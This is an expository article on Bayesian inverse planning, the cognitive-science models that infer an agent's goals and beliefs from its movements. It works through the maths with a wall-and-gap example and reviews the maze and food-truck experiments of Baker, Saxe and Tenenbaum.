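# Bayesian inverse planning: explaining behaviour by inferring goals and beliefs, and what it implies for learned world models

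## The idea of explaining behaviour by working back from a rational plan

Bayesian inverse planning is a family of models in cognitive science of how people explain what others do. In these models, an observer assumes that another person's actions follow a roughly sensible plan, and works backwards to the goals and beliefs that would have made the plan sensible. The models are called Bayesian because this backward step uses Bayes' rule of probability. Cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed them from 2005 onwards, mostly by showing people simple figures moving across a map and comparing the viewers' judgements with the output of a program.

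*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) introduces its version of the idea with a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From the office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

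People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation. They also conclude that he set out thinking it was probably behind the building.

Their explanation combines the student's goal, desires, belief and percepts in a way that makes sense of his walk. His goal is the lunch he is trying to reach, which depends on his desires, meaning how much he likes each truck. His belief about the far spot was formed before he could see it, and was false. His percepts are the things within his line of sight at each step. Without the false belief the detour would be a waste of effort, because a man who knew what was parked behind the building would have stopped at the Korean truck. Baker and colleagues point out that the evidence that he wants Mexican food is stronger once he has rounded the building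 than it was at the office door, and stronger again once he has turned back. An observer can also infer facts about the world from the student's behaviour. If the observer could not see the far spot, and watched him go round the building and stay there, they would infer that a truck was parked there and that he preferred it to the Korean one.

### Where the idea comes from

People readily see purposes in bare movement. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the first group, 34 women, to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. All the others described the shapes as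 living beings, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film produced which interpretations. At one point, the disc enters the rectangle while the two triangles are striking each other. In a second group of 36 viewers, who had been told to treat the shapes as persons, 33 wrote that the disc went in out of fear or for protection. Heider and Simmel attributed this agreement largely to the simultaneous fight. Viewers were explaining a movement by what it would achieve in its situation, but Heider and Simmel could describe only case by case how viewers got from the movement to its purpose.

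The philosopher Daniel Dennett, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971), asked when it is useful to explain a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this strategy the intentional stance and distinguished it from two others. In the physical stance, we predict behaviour from the laws of nature. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. In the design stance, we predict from what a thing is built to do, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing its mechanism. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), stresses that this test is pragmatic.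 Any object whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way, including some computers, counts as an intentional system, whether or not it really has beliefs.

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely thought that infants can explain actions without attributing mental states. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) starts from the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "It wanted to be on the other side" cites a mental state that came before the action, whereas "To get to the other side" cites an outcome that comes after it. The second explanation is teleological, which means that it relates an action, an end state and the physical constraints of the scene. It succeeds only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach the end state under those constraints. Csibra and Gergely call this condition the principle of rational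 action. A circle that jumps over a block to reach another circle satisfies the principle. The same jump without the block violates it, and infants of nine and twelve months look longer at that jump. To apply the principle, an infant needs only her own view of the obstacle and the outcome. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) adds that the same principle later guides reasoning about mental states.

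The teleological stance cannot explain the food-truck scene, because the student's walk is not an efficient route to anything on the map. Csibra and Gergely foresaw such cases, which arise whenever someone pretends or acts on a false belief. They proposed that the child keeps the same principle but applies it to fictional states of affairs as well as real ones. She imagines a Mexican truck behind the building and treats it as something the actor believes is there and wants. They compare this to the invention of imaginary numbers, which mathematicians introduced so that every real number would have a square root. They conceded that their infant data could not exclude a rival view, on which infants attribute goals to minds from the start and merely take a short cut.

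Computer scientists reached a similar problem through engineering. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each situation, and works out which behaviour maximises its total reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from optimal behaviour. They intended the method both for learning skills from an expert and for studying what a natural system is optimising. They first characterised all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The central difficulty is that there are many of them. Even a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone can't identify the reward function, and choosing one requires a further assumption.

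### What the Bayesian models added

In 2005 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe combined the psychological and computational strands in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, and identified a shortcoming in each. Gergely and Csibra had described infants as if they deduced the goal from the action, the constraints and the principle of rational action. But such a deduction is rarely possible, because people do not plan perfectly and many combinations of goals and beliefs usually fit what an observer has seen. Inverse reinforcement learning provided the mathematics but allowed rewards of almost any shape, whereas people attribute goals with a definite structure, such as reaching a particular object by way of a particular place. Baker and colleagues also distinguished their approach from statistical methods that learn, from many examples, what an agent does at each location. That knowledge becomes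 useless when a wall is moved, whereas an observer who knows the goal and expects efficient planning can predict the new path at once.

Researchers often describe vision as inverse graphics, and inverse planning borrows this idea. A graphics program computes an image from a description of a scene, and the visual system has to recover the scene from the image. Similarly, planning leads from goals and beliefs to actions, and an observer has to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions.

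Inverse planning starts with a generative model, which describes how the observations come about. In the student's case, what is parked where affects what he sees, what he sees affects what he believes, and his beliefs and desires guide his steps. The last part of the model, the forward planner, gives the probability of each step. It makes good steps more likely than bad ones but does not rule out the bad ones, since real people hesitate and take wrong turns. The observer also has a prior, the probability of each candidate explanation before the student moves. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability that the student would have walked as he did if that explanation were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation given the observed walk.

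The explanation that the student likes Korean food best is plausible beforehand, but its likelihood is low because such a student would be unlikely to walk past the Korean truck. A preference for Lebanese food would explain the first half of the walk but not the second. Every step is likely if he likes Mexican food best and Korean second, and hoped the Mexican truck was round the corner. Every step is also likely if he likes Korean food best but first wanted to walk to the corner of the building and back. That explanation has a lower prior, because few people have that particular wish.

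Baker and colleagues tested this trade-off on 16 people, who watched an animated mouse run through a box with one inner wall to a piece of cheese. The viewers had learned that the mouse took a more or less direct path. In one condition, it did so on four runs from different starting places. In the other, it ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box each time, then to the cheese. The first run was the same in both conditions and was consistent with either a direct path or a detour. After each run, the viewers rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place. They initially favoured the direct path in both conditions, but in the detour condition their average confidence in another detour rose with every run. A prior in favour of simple goals, gradually outweighed by evidence, produces this pattern, but deduction without degrees of confidence does not. However,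 these figures are group averages, which can rise smoothly even if individual viewers change their minds abruptly after different runs.

Four years later, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied the prior itself in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They begin with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Each explanation makes different assumptions about goals: a single fixed goal pursued with a lot of noise, a goal that can change along the way, or a final goal with a subgoal before it. They built a separate model for each set of assumptions. They also included a simple rule of thumb, that an agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards, and showed that this rule is a special case of the changing-goal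 model in which goals may change freely after every step. Rival accounts of how people understand action were now programs whose numerical output could be compared with people's ratings.

In the 2005 and 2009 models, the actor sees the whole map, so his beliefs always match the facts. These models therefore could not yet explain the example of the student and the missing truck. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), included actors whose perspective differs from the observer's, and his name for the framework is still used for the 2017 food-truck model.

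### What the theory is about

Baker and colleagues offer a computational-level theory, a term from the vision scientist David Marr. Such a theory specifies the problem a mind solves and the answer the evidence supports, but leaves open how the mind gets there, so a passer-by need not multiply probabilities in her head. The 2017 program weighs all combinations of belief and desire at once, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a person might work in steps. She could first assume that the student has no particular view about the far spot, infer his tastes from the whole walk, and then use those tastes to work out what he must have believed at the start. They would still call this joint inference, because her conclusions about belief and desire depend on each other.

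The theory is equally neutral in an older dispute over whether people understand others by applying a theory of how minds work or by using their own planning abilities to simulate the other person's. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their models make sense on either view. They proposed testing between the two by measuring how observers themselves plan in some setting, inverting a model of that planning, and checking whether it predicts how they interpret others there. Because of this neutrality, a match between a program's answers and people's answers is good evidence about what people conclude but rather weak evidence about how they do it. A quick rule that happened to yield the same answers would fit just as well.

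The experiments measure how observers explain actions, not how actors produce them. The food-truck animations have no real actor, because the experimenters laid out the student's path, much as Heider and Simmel moved pieces of cardboard about on a glass plate. A close fit between the model and people's judgements therefore shows what people assume about how others plan, but it is not direct evidence of how people actually plan.

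People may sometimes plan as rationally as observers assume. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that people plan well when they move through space towards food, an ancient problem, and that they rightly expect the same of others. Elsewhere observers may credit people with more rationality than they have. Psychologists have documented many choices that violate the standard theory of rational decision, and Baker and colleagues think our surprise at these results is perhaps the best evidence that our intuitive theory of minds assumes rationality. That evidence seems weak, since a result can also surprise people because it contradicts what they learned in an economics course. Their 2009 comparison with intuitive physics is more persuasive. People's intuitive physics is in some cases simpler than real mechanics and serves them well enough, and a rational planner could likewise be a useful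 first approximation to other people.

The distinction between observer and actor matters for world models, which are learned models that predict or explain observations by representing what causes them. Suppose engineers train one on records people have left behind, such as text, video and purchase logs. The causes of these records include the goals and beliefs of the people who produced them, such as the student's hope for a Mexican truck, and some of those beliefs were false. To account for the records, the model might need internal variables that stand for these goals and beliefs, or it might need only regularities in the records, like a viewer who has noticed that people who walk past one truck often come back to it. Success in modelling human observers does not show which is true, because a machine may solve the observer's problem differently, and because the records depend on how actors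 really behave, including their lapses. Human records also contain many explanations by observers, in novels, gossip and court judgments. A machine could learn the folk theory of rational action from these as one more pattern in the text, without using it to work out why any particular writer wrote what he did.

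## The mathematics, with a worked example

To infer a goal from an action, an observer has to know how likely the action would be under each possible goal. The models of 2005 and 2009 take this probability from a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal description of a planning problem. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each action. The agent in an MDP always knows the current state.

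Baker and colleagues illustrate this with golf. The state is the hole, the score, the number of strokes so far and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and a difficult shot may land in many places. Each stroke costs 1, so a rational player tries to take as few as possible. In their simpler mazes, the state is the agent's square and the layout of walls and possible goals, and every move succeeds. The agent can step in eight directions or stay where it is. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2, in proportion to distance. Standing still also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. The costs stop once it reaches its goal.

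### From costs to choices

A step away from the goal can be the right one if it leads round an obstacle, so the value of an action has to include the costs still to come. In 2005 Baker and colleagues defined it as follows:

Q(s, a) = −C(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, the value of action a in state s is the value of the state it leads to, minus the cost of the action. If the action could lead to several states, the sum averages their values, weighted by probability. V(s′) is minus the expected total cost of getting from s′ to the goal, so it is zero at the goal and usually lower further away. These values depend on the goal and the walls, so a program has to recompute them for each combination.

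A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. Real agents sometimes do not, and the models allow for this with the softmax rule:

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. An agent in state s with goal g takes action a with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value. The denominator sums this exponential over all available actions so that their probabilities add up to one. The parameter β, which is never negative, sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If one action is d steps better than another, the agent is exp(βd) times as likely to take it.

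The values and the choices depend on each other, because a square's value depends on how many wrong turns the agent will take on the way home from it. The 2005 program handles this with value iteration, a standard method that starts with a guess for every square's value and recalculates the values until they stop changing.

### Around the wall or through the gap

Suppose an agent stands on one side of a wall with a gap in it, and the observer knows of two possible goals on the other side, A and B. Reaching A takes 10 steps around the end of the wall or 12 through the gap. Reaching B takes 12 steps around or 8 through. The agent goes around the end of the wall.

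In the maze models the agent chooses again at every square, but the logic is easier to follow with a single choice between two routes. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, score each action by the estimated cost of the best plan that begins with it. Applied to the two routes with β = 0.5, this version of softmax gives:

P(around | A) = exp(−0.5 × 10) / [exp(−0.5 × 10) + exp(−0.5 × 12)] = 0.73

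P(around | B) = exp(−0.5 × 12) / [exp(−0.5 × 12) + exp(−0.5 × 8)] = 0.12

An agent that wants A will probably go around, though not certainly, since the other route is only two steps longer. An agent that wants B will rarely go around, because doing so wastes four steps. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities of actions into probabilities of goals:

P(g | actions) = P(actions | g) P(g) / Σ P(actions | g′) P(g′)

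The posterior probability of goal g is its likelihood times its prior, divided by the sum of the same product over all the goals. If the observer thought A and B equally probable beforehand, then:

P(A | around) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.86

Without the gap, the agent must go around the end of the wall to reach either goal, so the likelihood is 1 for each and the probability of A stays at 0.50. The agent moves exactly as before, but the observer learns nothing about its goal. The movement was evidence in the first case only because the agent could have used the gap and did not. Viewers of the 2009 animations drew this distinction too. Baker and colleagues call it a counterfactual inference, meaning that it depends on what the agent would have done with a different goal. They also mention a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs. The eggs could equally be for a frittata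 or a soufflé, so an observer can't tell from the errand which is on the menu.

For a longer path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices:

P(path | g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

We can multiply the step probabilities because, given the goal and the current square, the next step doesn't depend on earlier ones. We can also multiply across separate trips with the same goal. One trip around the wall makes A about 6.1 times as probable as B, and two make it about 38 times as probable, which gives A a probability of 0.97.

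Knowing the probable goal also helps the observer predict what the agent will do next:

P(next | past) = Σ P(next | g) P(g | past)

To predict the next action, the observer calculates its probability under each goal, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how probable the goal is given the agent's past actions. Suppose that, after the first trip, builders cut a second gap in the wall. This shortens the route through the wall to A from 12 steps to 8, while the shortest route through to B still takes 8. An agent bound for A now goes through with probability 0.73, and one bound for B with probability 0.88. The goals A and B have probabilities 0.86 and 0.14, so the observer expects the agent to go through with probability 0.75, even though it has only seen the agent go around.

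### What β does

Changing β in the wall example, with everything else the same, changes how much the observer learns from the detour:

| β | P(around given A) | P(around given B) | P(A given around) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.490 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

When β is close to zero, the agent moves almost at random, so its route gives almost no evidence about its goal. At β = 2, a single detour is nearly conclusive, but this confidence is justified only if the agent is that reliable. An agent with β = 2 that wanted B would take the detour only about once in 3,000 trips. If real agents make this mistake more often, an observer who assumes β = 2 will sometimes be almost certain of the wrong goal.

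In these studies β describes the observer's expectations. Baker and colleagues chose the value that best reproduced the viewers' ratings, and did not measure it from how anyone walked.

Because β always multiplies a cost, doubling β also has the same effect as doubling every cost. From the agent's choices alone, an observer cannot distinguish someone who minds every extra step twice as much from someone who is twice as reliable at avoiding extra steps. The maze models avoid this problem by fixing the cost of a step in advance. Softmax also treats mistakes as random and makes costlier ones less likely, so no value of β describes a person who makes the same mistake every time, such as always underestimating the length of a familiar road.

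### When the agent may not know about the gap

So far the observer has assumed that the agent knows the layout. Suppose instead that the agent has a probability of 0.5 of being unaware of the gap, whichever goal it has, and that an unaware agent always goes around. There are now four explanations of the detour, each with a prior of 0.25:

| Goal | Knows about the gap? | P(around) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
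| A | yes | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| A | no | 1 | 0.35 |
| B | yes | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| B | no | 1 | 0.35 |

Adding the two rows for A gives 0.61, down from 0.86. Ignorance would explain the detour equally well for either goal, so the detour is weaker evidence for A. Adding the two rows for an unaware agent gives 0.70, up from 0.50, so the observer also learns about the agent's belief from the same movement.

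The observer has to infer goal and belief together, because each conclusion depends on the other. If the observer later learns that the agent wanted B, the probability that the agent was unaware rises to 0.89, since hardly anything else would explain the longer walk. If the agent turns out to have wanted A, that probability falls to 0.58. An observer who first inferred the goal by assuming the agent knew everything, and only then asked about its belief, would start from an overconfident 0.86 for the goal.

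In a 2011 paper with Saxe and Tenenbaum, Baker gives an everyday example. Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. But he might be almost sure that it is closed and need the book so badly that he goes anyway. That explanation becomes more likely if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday, when few people would expect to get in. If he arrives after hours holding a book that is due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box. A strong desire can make up for a weak belief, so the observer has to use the context to choose between explanations.

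### Planning without seeing everything

The awareness example treats belief as all-or-nothing and fixed, but people hold beliefs in degrees and learn as they move. To represent this, the later models use a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. The belief of the student looking for lunch gives the probabilities that the far parking spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

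For a single action, Baker and colleagues wrote the observer's inference in 2017 as:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The left side is the probability of the agent's beliefs B, desires D and percepts P and of the situation S, given the action A. P before a bracket means "probability of". B includes both B₀, the agent's belief before it looks, and B₁, its belief afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer must rescale the results to add up to one. The last term on the right is the observer's prior. The other three terms are the likelihood and are easiest to read from right to left, the order in which the events happen.

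P(P | S), the perception term, is the probability that the agent has percept P in situation S. The program draws straight lines of sight from the agent's position in all directions and assumes that the agent sees everything these lines reach before a building blocks them.

P(B₁ | P, B₀) is belief update, the step from the old belief to the new one. The agent is itself a Bayesian reasoner here, and Baker writes out its rule in the 2011 paper:

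b₁(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) b₀(y)

The agent's new degree of belief in a possible world y is proportional to its old one multiplied by the probability of observing o from position x if y were the real world. When the student sees a Lebanese truck in the far spot, the probability of every world with something else in that spot falls to zero, or close to zero if the model allows for errors in perception.

P(A | B₁, D) describes planning. It uses the same softmax rule as before, but the value of an action now depends on the agent's beliefs. In the 2011 version, each action gives a reward of −1, and eating at a truck gives a reward between −20 and 100, depending on how much the student likes the food.

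A small calculation shows how belief and desire combine in this last factor. Suppose the Korean truck is 3 steps away and worth 50 to the student, and each step subtracts 1. Going straight there earns him 47. Walking to the far spot takes 12 steps, so he earns 68 if a Mexican truck worth 80 is there. If it is not, he returns to the Korean truck, having walked 20 steps in total, and earns 30. Walking to the far spot has the higher expected reward if he believes the probability that the Mexican truck is there is above 0.45. If Mexican food were worth 100 to him, the threshold would be 0.29. An observer who sees him set off for the far spot learns that his belief and desire together were strong enough to justify the trip, but not how much each contributed.

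The student goes to look only because looking may lead to a better lunch, so the plan automatically includes the value of information without a separate wish to find things out. Baker and colleagues point out that if the building had a window that let him see the far spot but not walk to it, the model would in some cases predict that he goes to the window first, provided that it was closer. People do mention wanting to find something out when they explain such a walk, but Baker and colleagues leave explicit goals of this kind to future work.

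Suppose now that the agent in the wall example walks past the gap in full view of it and still goes around. If it is certain to notice the gap, the probability that it wants A returns to 0.86. The 2011 model, however, allows a small probability that the agent fails to notice something in plain sight. If an unaware agent overlooks the gap one time in ten, the probability that it wants A is 0.82 and the probability that it is still unaware is 0.11. An MDP assumes that the agent sees everything at once, so it could not include the 0.35 for an unaware agent who wants B.

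### Learning about the world by watching someone

The observer may also be the one who cannot see. The equation above includes the situation S among the things to infer, and so the same model can work out facts about the world from what the agent does. For a whole path, Baker and colleagues add up over everything that might have been in the agent's mind:

P(y | path) ∝ P(y) Σ P(b, r, path | y)

Given the agent's path, the probability that the world is y is proportional to the prior probability of y times the probability that an agent in that world would have taken this path. The second of these probabilities is a sum over all the beliefs b and rewards r that the agent might have had.

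Suppose the observer knows that the agent wants B, but stands where the wall hides the gap and can't tell whether it is open or blocked. The agent can see the gap, and goes around. The agent would do this with probability 0.12 if the gap were open and probability 1 if it were blocked. Starting from equal priors, the observer infers that the gap is blocked with probability 0.89. This equals the earlier probability that an agent bound for B was unaware of the gap, because an agent who doesn't know about a gap behaves the same way as one who knows it is blocked. The observer can tell the two apart only by knowing what the agent could see.

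Ying and colleagues designed a treasure hunt to study this kind of learning. A player needs a coloured amulet to pass a barrier, and only one wizard of each colour has it. The player does not know which wizard that is, but a second agent does. The player incurs a small penalty for each step they watch this agent take and a larger one for each step they take themselves. On one map, the model inferred that the wizard at the top right had the blue amulet when the second agent turned right at its third step, before the agent reached the wizard. After the experimenters added two more blue wizards, the model watched for seven steps, until the agent had walked past another candidate. On average, human players stopped watching at about the same points.

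### Which goals to expect

Everything above depends on the observer's prior over goals, or goal prior. In 2009 Baker and colleagues used three models, M1, M2 and M3, to explain the woman who turns back in the street. The models differ only in this prior.

M1 assumes the agent pursues one fixed goal until reaching it, so in this model only a low β can explain a departure from the shortest path.

M2 lets the goal change. After each action the agent picks its goal afresh with probability γ, so M2 with γ = 0 is the same as M1. Suppose that our agent goes around the wall and then takes a step towards B, and that this step is nine times as likely if it now wants B as if it wants A. Under M1 the detour and the new step are evidence about the same goal, and the probability of A falls from 0.86 to 0.41. For M2, suppose that an agent picking afresh is equally likely to pick A or B. With γ = 0.25, the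 possibility of a switch lowers the probability of A to 0.77 before the new step, and the step then lowers it to 0.27. With γ = 1 the detour has no effect on the result and the probability of A falls to 0.10, which is the rule of thumb based only on the last movement.

M3 keeps a single final goal but allows subgoals on the way, and the parameter κ sets their prior probability. M2 and M3 both explain detours but make different predictions. Someone who changed her mind yesterday (M2) has no particular reason to take the same detour today, whereas someone with a regular errand (M3) does.

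An observer who can add unlimited subgoals can explain any path perfectly by supposing that the agent wanted to visit every square it crossed. Baker and colleagues rely on Bayes' rule to prevent this, an effect statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor. A more complex goal makes the observed path more likely but has a lower prior, partly because the probability is divided among so many complex goals. In the 2005 model, any square could be a subgoal, so there were far more goals with a detour than without one. Baker and colleagues also weighted the prior directly in favour of simple goals.

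Suppose that κ is 0.5 and that the observer spreads this probability over 100 squares. Reaching B with no subgoal then has a prior 100 times that of reaching B by way of one particular square. Suppose the agent then reaches B by a detour through that square that adds four steps. With β = 0.5 and a choice of two routes, the detour has probability 0.12 if the agent simply wants B, and 1 if it means to pass through the square. Seeing the detour therefore raises the odds of the subgoal by a factor of about 8.4. If we compare only these two explanations, the subgoal now has a probability of 0.08. This rises to 0.41 after a second trip from a different starting place, with the same square on the way and the same extra distance, then to 0.86 after a third such trip and 0.98 after a fourth. With a shorter detour, the observer would need to see more trips, since a one-step detour raises the odds by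 a factor of only 2.6.

An example from the literature is a commuter who strays slightly from the direct route home. One small deviation is probably chance. Going a few blocks out of the way at the same spot every evening suggests an errand, and passing the same shop even when coming home from somewhere else, such as the doctor's, suggests it much more strongly.

The same razor penalises explanations that are too vague, such as Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. In a softmax model, an agent with no rewards and no costs takes each route with probability 0.5. If we add this indifferent agent to A and B with equal priors, the posterior probability after one trip around the wall is 0.54 for A and 0.37 for indifference. After four trips, A has 0.82. Indifference becomes less probable because A gives the observed route a probability higher than 0.5.

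The prior also limits what the observer can infer, because no evidence can raise the probability of a goal whose prior is zero. For the 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues allowed M3 at most one subgoal. If a commuter stopped at both the market and the post office every evening, M3 could explain only one stop as an errand and would have to treat the other as a navigation error.

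## Maze and food-truck experiments with adults

In 2009 Baker and colleagues compared their models' predictions with people's ratings in three maze experiments, and in 2017 they did the same in two food-truck experiments. They also ran simpler models on the same scenes to test whether the extra parts of their main models improved the agreement with people.

Baker and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if a model's predictions and people's average ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A model with more adjustable parameters can score higher just because it is more flexible. To correct for this, they repeatedly split the scenes at random, fitted the parameters to one part and calculated the correlation on the other. The results are called cross-validated correlations.

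The maze study compared M1 (one fixed goal), M2 (a goal that can change), M3 (a final goal with a possible subgoal) and the last-movement heuristic, the rule that an agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. In the first experiment, viewers judged the goal of an agent partway through its journey. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point on it. In the third, they predicted the agent's next journey.

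| Model | Goal so far | Earlier goal | Next journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-movement heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

### Judging the goal of a moving agent

In the first experiment, 16 members of MIT's subject pool watched a small circle move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, leaving a trail. Across the 99 different scenes, goals A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, and goal C was in one of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some scenes it had a gap. The circle went around the wall or through the gap. When the animation paused, the viewer chose the most likely goal, then rated how likely the other two were compared with it, on a nine-point scale from "Equally likely" to "Extremely unlikely".

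M2 fitted the ratings best, but the heuristic was only 0.01 behind, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). In most scenes the last step and the whole path point to the same letter, so using the whole path makes little difference to a model's fit.

Baker and colleagues therefore analysed the tenth and eleventh steps of the scenes with a gap separately. In one of these scenes, the agent has gone around the end of the wall, although the gap was the shorter way to B. Its tenth step leads equally towards A and B. The heuristic uses only that step, so it rates the two goals almost equally. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and M1, M2 and M3 also gave A a higher probability.

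If the eleventh step is still ambiguous, viewers still favour A, as the three planning models predict. If it leads clearly towards B, viewers switch to B at once. M1 still favours A, because it must explain the whole path with one goal and most of the path counts against B. M3 moves only weakly towards B. M2 matches the viewers in both cases because it can treat the turn as a change of goal. These two steps account for all the scenes where the heuristic was badly wrong, and for most of those where M1 and M3 were.

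This is good evidence that viewers take the earlier path into account. It is weaker evidence that they use a planner, because the heuristic, a special case of M2, also uses the forward planner to calculate how likely the last step was under each goal, given the walls. The 2009 study did not include a rival model without a planner, such as one that measured only the angle between the agent's heading and each letter.

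Baker and colleagues also averaged the ratings across viewers, after rescaling each viewer's ratings to add up to one. An average of about two to one for A could come from 16 people who each lean mildly towards A, or from eleven who are sure of A and five who are sure of B. Only the first case would show that a single observer holds graded beliefs like those in the model. Since every viewer rated every scene, the averages describe these 16 people fairly well, but all 16 came from one university's subject pool.

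Viewers were told that scientists had collected videos of an intelligent alien species, that each video showed a different alien moving towards a different goal, and that aliens could pass through gaps but not through walls. So the experiment does not test whether people would see the circle as an agent without being told. Baker and colleagues accept that observers outside the laboratory often have to decide first whether something is an agent. They were working on a model with an extra level, which first infers whether a moving thing is an intentional agent, an animal without intentions or an inanimate object, and then infers a specific explanation of that kind.

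The viewers and the models were also both limited to a list of three goals, so "exploring" or "lost" was not a possible answer. The task therefore left out the step of thinking of candidate explanations, which may be the hardest part of understanding a stranger in the street.

The models also had information that the viewers lacked: the cost of each step, the softmax rule and the fact that every move succeeds. Baker and colleagues reply that people plausibly already know this, since they expect others to care about distance, usually choose the better option and end up where they meant to go. They add that future research should test these assumptions directly.

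### Looking back at an earlier goal

The second experiment used another 16 people and 95 scenes made from the same paths. Viewers first saw the path up to the last stopping point used in the first experiment. A red cross then marked an earlier point, and viewers rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point.

M1 and M3 fell to 0.57 and 0.58. Both assume that one final goal explains the whole path, so for a given path their inferences are the same at every point. People's ratings shifted towards the goal suggested by the end of the path as the cross neared it, and people were less certain overall than in the first experiment.

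Baker and colleagues call this definitive evidence that people represent changing goals when they judge in retrospect. The evidence is strong for this task, but the task encourages answers that involve changing goals. Asking what someone had in mind at one moment suggests that they may have had something else in mind at another. The new instructions also described the scientists as "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

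Baker and colleagues use both points to explain why the best-fitting parameters changed. For M2, β fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second. With β = 2, an agent is about 7.4 times as likely to take an action as an alternative that is one step worse. With β = 0.5, it is only 1.6 times as likely. The probability that the agent picks a new goal after each step rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Viewers seem either to have assumed a more erratic alien, perhaps because of the wording, or to have been less sure of their answers in a harder task. In either case, β is not a constant of people's folk psychology, so a value fitted to one experiment can't simply be reused in the next.

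The heuristic scored 0.91, again close to M2's 0.95. With such a high probability of changing goals, M2 itself relies mainly on the steps near the cross, so the two models differ less than before.

### Predicting the next journey

In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien travel to an orange triangle. They then saw two paths it might take from a new starting place, one direct and one passing through a particular square, and rated which was more likely. They watched up to four journeys by the same alien, all of which stayed on screen, and gave a new rating after each.

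The eight conditions varied whether the alien took the shortest route or a detour, whether a wall was present, and whether the possible subgoal square was near the triangle or farther away. The wall makes this a good test of planning. In one condition, the alien passed over the square just above the wall because that was the shortest way round. In another, it passed over the same square with no wall present. Viewers inferred a subgoal only in the second case, where nothing but an interest in the square would explain the detour.

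An observer who only noticed which square the alien kept visiting would expect it to return there in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to know what the shortest route would have been, which a forward planner calculates. Viewers also became surer of the subgoal with each repeated detour, and were surer when the detour was longer. M3 reproduced these patterns, with a correlation of 0.96 between its predictions and viewers' ratings. Baker and colleagues calculated this correlation from 32 average ratings, after passing the model's odds through an S-shaped curve to make them comparable with the ratings.

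M1 scored −0.03 because it always predicts the direct path. M2 and the heuristic treat a detour as a change of mind rather than a regular stop. Neither could predict the next journey until Baker and colleagues extended them, and even then both scored only 0.54.

M2 has a full planner and memory of the path but did no better than the heuristic, and M1, which also has a planner, did much worse. The heuristic's failure therefore does not by itself show that people plan. To predict a journey from a new place, an observer needs a goal that stays the same from one journey to the next and a way to work out a route to it. Only M3 had both and could also represent the errand.

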